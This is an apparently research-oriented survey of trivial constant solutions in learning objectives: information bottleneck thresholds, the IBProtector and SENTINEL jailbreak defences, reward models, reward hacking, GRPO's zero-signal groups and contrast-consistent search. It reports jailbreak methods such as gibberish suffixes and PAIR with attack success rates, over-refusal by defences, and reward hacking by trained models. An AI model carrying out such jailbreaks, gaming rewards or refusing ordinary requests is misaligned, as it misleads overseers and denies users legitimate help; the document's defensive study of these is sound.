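It is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when both record the same fair coin toss. The information bottleneck uses it to define good compression. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ the thing we care about, and $T$ a compressed version of $X$. The task is to choose $T$ to minimize

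$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term penalizes all the information $T$ retains about the input, and the second rewards the information $T$ provides about $Y$. If $T$ is empty, meaning it is the same message for every input, the objective is 0.

If $\beta$ is at most 1, no other message can do better. Because $T$ depends only on $X$, it reveals nothing more about $Y$ once $X$ is known, so $I(T;Y \mid X) = 0$. The chain rule splits what $T$ reveals about $X$ and $Y$ together in two ways:

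$$I(T;X) + I(T;Y \mid X) = I(T;Y) + I(T;X \mid Y)$$

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(T;Y) \le I(X;T)$. This is the data processing inequality, which states that processing $X$ cannot create information about $Y$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1 it follows that

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y) \ge (1-\beta)\, I(X;T) \ge 0$$

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, use this argument to show that learning requires $\beta > 1$. It usually requires more than that. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Y$ is the same toss with a 10% chance of being flipped. Copying $X$ costs 1 bit and reveals 0.531 bits about $Y$, so it beats the empty message only when $\beta$ exceeds $1/0.531$, or about 1.88. A deliberately noisy copy can succeed at a lower $\beta$:

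| Message | Information about $X$ | Information about $Y$ | Beats the empty message when $\beta$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0.531 | 1.88 |
| Copy, wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.320 | 1.66 |
| Copy, wrong 30% of the time | 0.119 | 0.075 | 1.58 |
| Copy, wrong 45% of the time | 0.0072 | 0.0046 | 1.56 |

The limit is $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.56. To see why, suppose a message makes one value of $X$ more likely, with probability $(1+\rho)/2$. It then carries

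$$f(\rho) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{2} + \frac{\rho^4}{12} + \frac{\rho^6}{30} + \dots\right)$$

bits about $X$. The 10% noise reduces $\rho$ to $0.8\rho$ for $Y$, so the message carries $f(0.8\rho)$ bits about $Y$. That multiplies the first term of the series by 0.64 and every later term by less. No message can therefore supply more than 0.64 bits about $Y$ for each bit about $X$, and only very faint messages come close.

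Wu and colleagues show that the threshold is always the inverse of the largest achievable ratio of $I(T;Y)$ to $I(X;T)$. Noisier labels lower the ratio and raise the threshold. In one experiment, they trained a neural version of the bottleneck to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. Below $\beta = 3.25$ the model did no better than guessing, and just above it accuracy rose sharply. The coin formula would put the threshold at $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8. The neural version's threshold is probably higher because it uses approximations that overestimate $I(X;T)$ and underestimate $I(T;Y)$. With very noisy labels, the transition came at around $\beta = 500$.

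Training may not find a useful message even when $\beta$ is above the threshold. Wu and colleagues prove that the gradient is zero at the empty message for every $\beta$. Above the threshold, a small random variation can grow into a useful message, but it may improve the objective only slightly at first. With $\beta = 1.7$ in the coin example, the copy that is wrong 10% of the time scores −0.013, barely better than the empty message's 0.

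### Filtering a prompt without deleting it

In *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that use added text or disguises to get harmful answers from a safety-trained model. Their defence, IBProtector, places a small language model called the extractor in front of the protected model. For each token $t$ of the prompt, the extractor outputs a probability $\pi_t$ of keeping it. IBProtector then samples a random mask from these probabilities and replaces each token the mask drops with a period. In one example, the prompt asked for guidance on physically harming people and ended in a string of gibberish. The protected model complied with the original prompt but refused after IBProtector replaced much of the gibberish with periods.

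Here $X$ is the full prompt, $T$ is the masked prompt, and $Y$ is the response the developer wants, which is a refusal for a jailbreak and an ordinary answer for a harmless question. Liu and colleagues weight compression instead of usefulness, so their $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. Under the plain objective, deleting the whole prompt would be optimal whenever $\alpha$ was at least 1.

They changed both terms of that objective. The compression term sometimes favoured keeping common words like "the", which carry little information and so cost little to keep. They replaced it with a KL penalty that compares each $\pi_t$ with a fixed target $r$:

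$$\mathcal{L}_M = \sum_t \left[\pi_t \ln\frac{\pi_t}{r} + (1-\pi_t)\ln\frac{1-\pi_t}{1-r}\right]$$

With the default $r = 0.5$, deleting a token with certainty and keeping it with certainty both carry a penalty of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. This discourages the extractor from deleting everything and from keeping everything. A lower $r$ favors deletion. At $r = 0.2$, the penalty is only 0.22 for deleting a token and 1.61 for keeping it. When Liu and colleagues lowered $r$, attacks succeeded less often, but the model also answered fewer harmless questions, sometimes replying that it was sorry but the request was unclear.

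The usefulness term had a different flaw, known as signalling. An extractor trained only to make the right response likely can convey it through the pattern of surviving tokens instead of their meaning, for instance by always leaving one particular comma in harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second KL penalty, this time on the protected model's predictions. With $\tilde X$ for the masked prompt, the new term is

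$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = -\sum_t \log p(Y_t \mid \tilde X, Y_{<t}) + \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(\cdot \mid \tilde X, Y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X, Y_{<t})\big]$$

The first part makes the desired response likely, and the second keeps the model's predictions close to its predictions from the full prompt. When a jailbreak succeeds, the two parts conflict because the full prompt leads the model to comply. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \alpha(\mathcal{L}_M + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}})$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ penalizes abrupt changes in $\pi_t$ between neighbouring tokens so that the surviving text comes in longer runs.

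The penalties on the mask also have a trivial solution. If $\pi_t = 0.5$ for every token, both are zero, and the extractor deletes half of every prompt at random, regardless of its content. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ pushes the extractor away from this solution. Comparisons with random masking suggest that the trained extractor did learn to use the prompt's content. PAIR, an attack that rewrites a harmful request until it works, had success rates of 34.2% on Vicuna and 40.0% on Llama 2 against a defence that deletes random tokens, compared with 19.2% and 16.7% against IBProtector.

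Harmless training prompts matter for the same reason as in TARS. The model might respond to a prompt reduced to periods with an apology that resembles the desired refusal, so deleting the whole prompt could score fairly well on jailbreaks. The training set contained 800 jailbreak prompts and 400 trivia questions, and deletion scores badly on the trivia questions. When Liu and colleagues made $\alpha$ too large, compression still dominated, and the model answered far fewer harmless questions.

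With the default settings, the share of harmless questions answered fell only from 97.8% to 96.5% on Vicuna and from 98.7% to 97.0% on Llama 2. But Liu and colleagues counted a question as answered if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so a wrong answer to a mangled question also counted. The test questions also came from the same trivia dataset as the harmless training prompts.

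A later test by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, was much less favourable. They used 2,000 harmless prompts from three datasets, only one of them the trivia set, and another 2,000 from OR-Bench, with GPT-4 judging the refusals. They were comparing IBProtector with their own defence, SENTINEL:

| Llama-2-7B with | Ordinary prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | PAIR attacks that succeeded |
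|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.9% | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| IBProtector | 33.5% | 87.8% | 3.0% |
| SENTINEL | 3.1% | 34.0% | 2.3% |

IBProtector refused about a third of ordinary prompts on Vicuna-7B as well. A competitor made these measurements, but they are consistent with how IBProtector was trained. Training on trivia questions teaches an extractor which words matter in those questions, but may teach it little about requests for advice or code.

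### Matching the prompt with the response

SENTINEL also tries to find the part of a prompt that reveals its purpose, but it gets help from the response. However elaborate the disguise, a model that falls for a jailbreak usually starts writing about what the attacker wanted. SENTINEL divides the prompt and the response so far into short overlapping windows and represents each window by the average of the model's internal activations. It then assigns weights $p$ to the prompt windows and $q$ to the response windows, each set summing to 1, by minimizing

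$$p^\top D_{xy}\, q - \alpha\left(p^\top D_{xx}\, p + q^\top D_{yy}\, q\right)$$

$D_{xy}$ contains the squared distances between prompt windows and response windows, and the other two matrices contain the squared distances between windows within each text. The first term favours windows with similar meanings. On its own, it has a degenerate optimum that puts all the weight on the closest pair, which may be too short to reveal what the user wants. The terms in brackets equal twice the variance of the selected windows, so subtracting them rewards a more varied selection.

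The variance reward makes the one-pair solution less attractive but does not always rule it out. If $m_p$ and $m_q$ are the weighted averages of the selected windows and $V_p$ and $V_q$ their variances, the objective equals

$$\lVert m_p - m_q \rVert^2 + (1 - 2\alpha)(V_p + V_q)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, so variance still raises the score they are minimizing, but half as much as before. The lowest possible score is then zero, which a single perfectly matched pair achieves. A mixture scores best only when no individual pair matches very closely. Above $\alpha = 0.5$, variance lowers the score, and at very high values the method would choose the most varied windows whether or not they matched.

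In Chen and colleagues' tests, $\alpha = 0$ gave the fewest false alarms but let more attacks through than $\alpha = 0.25$, and raising $\alpha$ above 0.25 increased both kinds of error. They also run the optimization for only five steps, which probably helps because the weights have little time to concentrate on one pair.

SENTINEL then builds several shortened texts from the highest-weighted tokens and measures how strongly each activates an internal direction associated with refusal. If the average activation is too high, it stops the response and refuses. SENTINEL still doubled Llama 2's refusals on OR-Bench, so finding the request is not enough to determine whether it is harmful.

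### Compression in judges and reward models

Other researchers compress text to make it easier to judge. *SecurityLingua* (2025) trains a compressor to highlight the true intention of a jailbreak prompt, because adversarial text can distract a general-purpose compressor. *JailMeter* (2026) instead compresses the model's response, keeping only what helps answer the malicious question, and judges from this evidence whether the attack succeeded. If such a compressor removed too much, every attack would seem to have failed.

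*InfoRM* (2024) applied the information bottleneck to reward models. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model converts each answer into an internal code before scoring it. To filter out irrelevant features, training maximizes the information these codes share with people's preferences and minimizes the information they share with the text.

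The weight on usefulness, $\beta$, is important when preferences are noisy. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons. If every comparison has a right answer and workers err independently at the same rate, each is wrong about 19% of the time. By the coin formula, the threshold for $\beta$ is then about 2.6. Below that, the optimal reward model gives every answer the same score. Real preferences don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a developer who chose $\beta = 2$ because it was comfortably above 1 could still end up with a code that carries no information.

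Miao and colleagues also use the codes to detect reward hacking. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that the codes of hacked answers lay far from the codes of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. They penalize this distance during training and track the share of answers that are statistical outliers, so that a developer can stop a run early. But both methods are applied to each answer separately, so a model that gave the same typical answer to everything might produce few outliers. Catching it would require measuring how much the answers differ from one another.

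### Variance penalties

A variance penalty does this for codes. Engineers use it in systems that learn by predicting their own internal representations. In Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, for example, an encoder turns a robot's camera image into a code of 256 numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next code. If the encoder gives every image the same code, the forecast is always right, although the code is useless. Lee therefore adds a penalty when the numbers vary too little across a batch:

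$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\text{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $z_j$ is the $j$th of the $d$ numbers, $\gamma$ is the desired standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the gradient finite. A second penalty, on correlations, discourages the encoder from copying one varying number into every position.

With weight $\lambda$ on the variance penalty, a constant encoder scores $\lambda(\gamma - \sqrt{\epsilon})$, and Lee points out that a positive $\lambda$ alone does not rule it out. A penalty excludes the constant solution only if some useful solution scores better. The coin example does not meet this condition at $\beta = 1.5$, because the objective rewards information about $Y$, but not enough for any message to score better than sending nothing.

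With Lee's settings ($\lambda = 25$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$), the constant encoder scores 24.75. Ignoring correlations, suppose a useful encoder has the desired variance and a prediction error of 30. Its score of 30 is worse than the constant encoder's. But if it multiplies all its codes by 0.4, the error falls to 4.8 and the variance penalty rises to 15, for a total of 19.8. The smaller codes preserve every distinction and score better than the constant encoder, although they never reach the desired variance.

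A code can vary and still be useless, since it could vary with the lighting and ignore the objects the robot has to move. The type of data also matters. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that this kind of prediction suits images better than text, because the surroundings of a missing image patch mostly determine it, while a missing phrase may have several good completions. Suppose two completions are equally likely and have codes of −1 and 1. The best single prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1. The encoder can remove that error by giving both completions the code 0, which erases the difference between them. Dinh and Vo trained comparable models on 100,000 images and 100,000 sentences. The image model's codes stayed varied, while the text model's codes became increasingly alike, and the text result held for five different samples of sentences.

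### A certificate against constant codes

Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs*, offer a way to prove that a code is not constant. They work with variational autoencoders, models that compress an image into a code and reconstruct the image from it. A fixed "teacher" assigns each image $x$ a probability distribution $q_x$ over a set of categories. A "student" that sees only the code tries to reproduce that distribution. If the code is constant, the student must give the same distribution $a$ for every image. With $\bar q$ for the teacher's average distribution, its expected loss is

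$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_x \,\|\, a) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_x \,\|\, \bar q) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, a)$$

The last term reaches its minimum of zero when the student outputs the teacher's average. The remaining term is the mutual information between the images and the teacher's categories, so a constant student's loss can't be lower than this mutual information. If a student's loss is lower, its code must vary with the image. The same reasoning applies to comparing a forecaster's Brier score with that of someone who always states the base rate. Zhang and colleagues require the student's loss to be at least 0.1 below the threshold to allow for error.

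They tested the certificate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one set of runs, training with a term that matched the student to the teacher gave a loss of 0.04, with a threshold of 0.69. Without that term, the loss was 4.61 and the threshold 0.64. When they restored the term and resumed training from the failed model, the loss fell to 0.06, with a threshold of 0.70. Two other sets of runs showed the same pattern.

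Passing guarantees little about the student's quality. Suppose the teacher sorts images into four equally common categories with complete certainty, so the threshold is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A student that recognizes one category but cannot tell the other three apart has a loss of $0.75 \ln 3$, or about 0.82, and passes easily.

Failing the certificate also does not prove that the code is constant. A student gets a loss of 4.61 when it assigns equal probability to 100 categories and the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one. Without the matching term, training does not push the student to learn the teacher's categories, even if the code contains the information needed to do so. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, some standard autoencoders failed the certificate although a classifier trained afterwards could make useful predictions from their codes.

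## Reward models that give every output the same score

If a reward model gives every answer the same score, a model trained on its scores has nothing to learn from. Only some methods of learning a reward rule out this solution. Even with those methods, nearly constant scores can stall training.

### A reward of zero

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes, and looks for a reward that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because every behaviour then earns the same total.

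Call the expert's action in each state $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from one state to another, $R$ the list of rewards for the states, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every state. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ lists the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as usual, so the condition means that no other action leads to better states on average. Setting $R = 0$ reduces it to $0 \ge 0$.

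Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose the reward with the largest margin, the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one. They cap the size of the rewards so that the margin can't grow without limit, and subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. If $\lambda$ is too large, the best reward is again zero in every state. Suppose an expert faces a single choice between two doors and always goes left, and let the reward be $r$ behind the left door and zero behind the right. The margin is $r$ and the penalty is $\lambda r$, which gives a total of $(1-\lambda)r$. The best $r$ is the cap when $\lambda$ is below 1 and zero when it is above 1.

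The margin remedy also assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 80% of trips between two places and side streets on the other 20%. Both routes can be optimal only if they have equal rewards, so a reward based on the type of road would have to be constant. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a later margin method has trouble with such imperfect behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends margin methods for cases where one reward function is clearly better than the others.

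Ziebart and colleagues drop the requirement that the expert be optimal. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and look for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match the expert's. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. It gives a path with features $f$ the probability

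$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f}}{Z}$$

where $\theta$ is the list of reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If all the weights are zero, every path is equally likely. That is the best fit only if the expert's average features equal those of a path picked at random. In the highway example, zero weights predict a 50–50 split, for an average log loss of 0.693 per trip. A reward of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, for the highway predicts the correct 80–20 split and lowers the loss to 0.500.

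This method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that paths become exponentially less likely as their reward falls. It can therefore handle occasional mistakes but not systematic ones. If a driver has never heard of a shortcut, the method infers that the driver dislikes it. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, which keeps the calculation manageable.

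They tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips withheld from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual one on average, compared with 75.3% for the margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

### Why nobody can hack a constant reward

A constant reward is useless, but it does have one safety property: increasing it can never make matters worse, because nothing increases it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that hardly any other imperfect reward has this property. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

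$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If one function is the true reward and the other a proxy for it, switching between these policies can improve the proxy and worsen the true result. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

Their theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Two reward functions are unhackable on this set only if either one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first condition.

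The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) F^\pi(s,a)$. A policy that can randomize can shift these counts slightly in any feasible direction. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions in which the two values rise fastest. If neither is zero and they differ by an angle $\varphi$, consider a small step along

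$$d = \frac{u_1}{\lVert u_1 \rVert} - \frac{u_2}{\lVert u_2 \rVert}$$

The step raises the first value in proportion to $\lVert u_1 \rVert (1 - \cos\varphi)$ and lowers the second in proportion to $\lVert u_2 \rVert (1 - \cos\varphi)$. The policies before and after the step therefore form a hackable pair. No such step exists if one direction is zero, as with a constant reward, or if both directions are the same.

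The argument only requires that policies can vary slightly in every direction, so the result still holds when considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Restricting the set to finitely many policies can avoid it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room, but becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 50% of the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

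Skalse and colleagues also stated that any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy that gives the same ranking is equivalent, one that reverses it is hackable, and one that scores them equally is constant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves its repaired reward unhackable on only two policies, the one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy. The proof is useful for comparing those two, but it gives no assurance about the policies that training passes through.

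A hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked during training. The definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, even if training would never reach them, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict. Making unhackability the goal of reward design would also create another objective with a trivial solution, a reward that gives every output the same score. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and validating a trained policy before deployment.

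### How labelled comparisons exclude the constant model

Reward models for language models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The loss for a pair in which $y_w$ won is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

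A reward model that gives every output the same score has a score difference of zero for every pair, so its loss is always $-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2$, or about 0.693. The highway example gives the same number because the maximum-entropy formula with two paths is the Bradley-Terry formula.

To see when a scorer does better, suppose it ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly and always puts the same gap $\Delta$ between the two scores. Its average loss is

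$$p \ln(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + (1-p)\ln(1 + e^{\Delta})$$

The slope of this expression at $\Delta = 0$ is $\frac{1}{2} - p$, which is negative if the scorer is right more than half the time. In that case, some small gap does better than the constant model, and the best gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Best gap | Loss at the best gap | Loss with a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 2.507 |
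| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 2.007 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.611 | 1.507 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.507 |

An overconfident scorer can do worse than a constant one, as the last column shows, but training corrects this by shrinking the gaps between scores. Unlike the information bottleneck, the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no threshold that the information must exceed before a varying score beats a constant one. This protection against constant scores depends on the human labels, so a method that must find its own labels without ground truth lacks it.

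Regularizers can also weaken the protection. In the 70% case, adding a penalty of $\Delta^2$ reduces the optimal gap from 0.85 to about 0.09. A squared penalty never makes the constant scorer optimal, because its slope is zero at $\Delta = 0$. However, a penalty of $\lambda|\Delta|$ makes the constant scorer optimal once $\lambda$ exceeds $p - \frac{1}{2}$, which is 0.2 in this case. Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute rewards can have a similar effect.

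Scores can also become nearly constant after the reward model has learned to rank answers well. For example, applying a sigmoid to raw scores of 6 and 8 gives 0.9975 and 0.9997. A reward model trained on pairs of very different answers may also give nearly the same score to the similar answers that one language model produces.

### Accurate reward models that make training slow

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this can be misleading, because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. They measure the separation by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the model in training:

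$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

Each answer updates the model in proportion to how far its score is from the average, so the updates are small if likely answers all have similar scores. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, with the variance measured at the start of training and averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

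Training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. The reward model only has to rank answers correctly to be accurate, so it can give almost the same score to every answer the language model is likely to produce. The same reward model may work well for another language model if it gives that model's likely answers more widely spread scores.

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of answers from the language model being trained (Pythia-2.8B) and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by flattening the true reward without changing its rankings. All scores were on a common scale.

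| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. Even training on the unflattened true reward was slower than training on some learned proxies for the first couple of epochs. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The second correlation is negative only because the six include a perfectly accurate model that was flattened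 by design, so it is weak evidence about accuracy in general. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward. With longer training, the true reward also levelled off sooner under the learned proxies and sometimes fell. The table suggests that training the reward model on the language model's own answers can improve both properties where they matter. Compared with training on the dataset alone, this doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those answers by 7 percentage points.

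The flattened reward would work as well as the original when only the ranking of outputs matters, for example if a developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### When a whole group gets the same score

GRPO is also less sensitive to flattening, because dividing by the group's spread cancels any change of scale. But it can't recover differences that have vanished. *ExTra* (2026) notes that when every output in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, then still affects the model, and it helps only if the reference model behaves better than the model being trained.

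For a model that refuses a harmless prompt 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain only refusals. Larger groups help until refusal is almost total:

| Refusal rate on the prompt | Only refusals in 8 samples | In 16 samples | In 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* defines a success rate below which most groups produce no gradient. For groups of eight, its formula gives a threshold of about 8.3%.

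An average success rate can hide the problem because prompts differ. If a model helps with every harmless prompt half the time, only 12.5% of groups of four responses have identical scores. If it always helps with half of the prompts and always refuses the rest, the average is the same but every group has identical scores. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that differences between prompts can only increase the share of these groups, which provide no training signal. In 800 groups of four from a training run on school mathematics problems, that share was 69%.

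When a helpful response does appear, it has a large effect. One helpful answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, while each refusal gets −0.38. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a model almost always succeeds, so successes get advantages near zero and the rare failures get large negative ones.

Graded rewards can provide a signal before the first fully helpful answer appears. Suppose seven bare refusals score 0.10 and an eighth response, with some relevant information, scores 0.14. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. This helps if small differences in score reflect progress towards a useful answer rather than a more polite refusal, as they might when a reward model gives partial credit for relevant alternatives. Graded rewards also stop helping where they saturate, as the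 TARS safety reward does below its harm threshold.

### Escaping flat regions

One common remedy is to discard groups whose responses all receive the same reward, since they carry no training signal, and sample replacements. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this technique, called dynamic sampling, as part of a method named DAPO. At a refusal rate of 99%, finding one useful group of eight takes about 13 attempts, or 104 responses. At 99.9%, it takes about 1,000 responses. If the model never helps with a prompt, resampling cannot produce a useful group, and a sampler that moves on to other prompts skips the ones where the model most needs to change.

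*EP-GRPO* also describes RL-ZVP, which keeps the uninformative groups and derives advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. A stock refusal involves little uncertainty, so RL-ZVP may provide little training signal for a model that refuses everything.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* compares each reward with a fixed reference rather than the group's average. A group in which every output fails then still produces an update, which makes those failures less likely and a success in a later group more likely. With groups of four, this method reached 73.8% accuracy on school mathematics, against 28.4% for a standard GRPO variant. With groups of eight, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%, so most of the advantage disappeared. The method probably works better in mathematics, where the model already solves some problems, than it would for a model that always refuses, because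 making one refusal less likely would only make other refusals more likely.

The effect of these lost groups on the final result is harder to determine. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with only wrong answers and relative performance. But a weaker model also produces only wrong answers on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance.

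A model can also fall into a flat region after it has learned to do well. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in a simulated auction where a small neural network bid against an opponent who always bid 5. Bids below 5 lost and earned nothing, and because the network paid whatever it bid when it won, the best bids were just above 5. Training therefore moved the network towards the edge of the region where it earned nothing, and one step too far could push it into that region. The researchers trained the network with REINFORCE, which weights each update by the reward earned, so a batch of lost auctions produced no update.

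The network started with bids around 10, well above the threshold. At the lowest of three fixed learning rates, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then collapsed to almost no reward. Limiting the size of each update prevented the collapse in every REINFORCE run. A smoother output function also helped at some learning rates. Subtracting a learned estimate of the expected reward made training steadier by giving lost auctions a negative weight, but this could help the network recover only while it still won occasionally.

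These remedies worked less well for a second method, which used a value network to estimate future rewards. Even with both small updates and a smooth output function, all three runs at the largest update size collapsed after earning substantial rewards. Kumar and colleagues examined a similar collapse in a run without these remedies. The value network estimated that bids just above 5 were worth about −5 and bids below 5 about 0, when their true values were about 15 and 10. Smaller steps could only have delayed the collapse, because the network rated the losing bids higher.

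## Labels chosen by consistency or agreement

Human labels keep a reward model from giving every answer the same score, but people cannot always supply good ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate people copies their mistakes, and a model trained on their ratings may make errors the raters can't detect. Some researchers therefore do without ground truth and look for labels with properties that true labels should have. For instance, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and competent raters tend to agree. But a constant label often has these properties too.

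### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues tried to read the answers to yes-or-no questions from a language model's internal activations. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". A probe, which is a linear function followed by a sigmoid, converts the activations for each statement into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. For each question, the loss is

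$$\underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe can satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term adds a loss of 0.25 for that answer. A probe could satisfy the confidence term just as uselessly by giving both statements a probability of 0, but the consistency term penalizes that.

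| Output for "Yes" and "No", on every question | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

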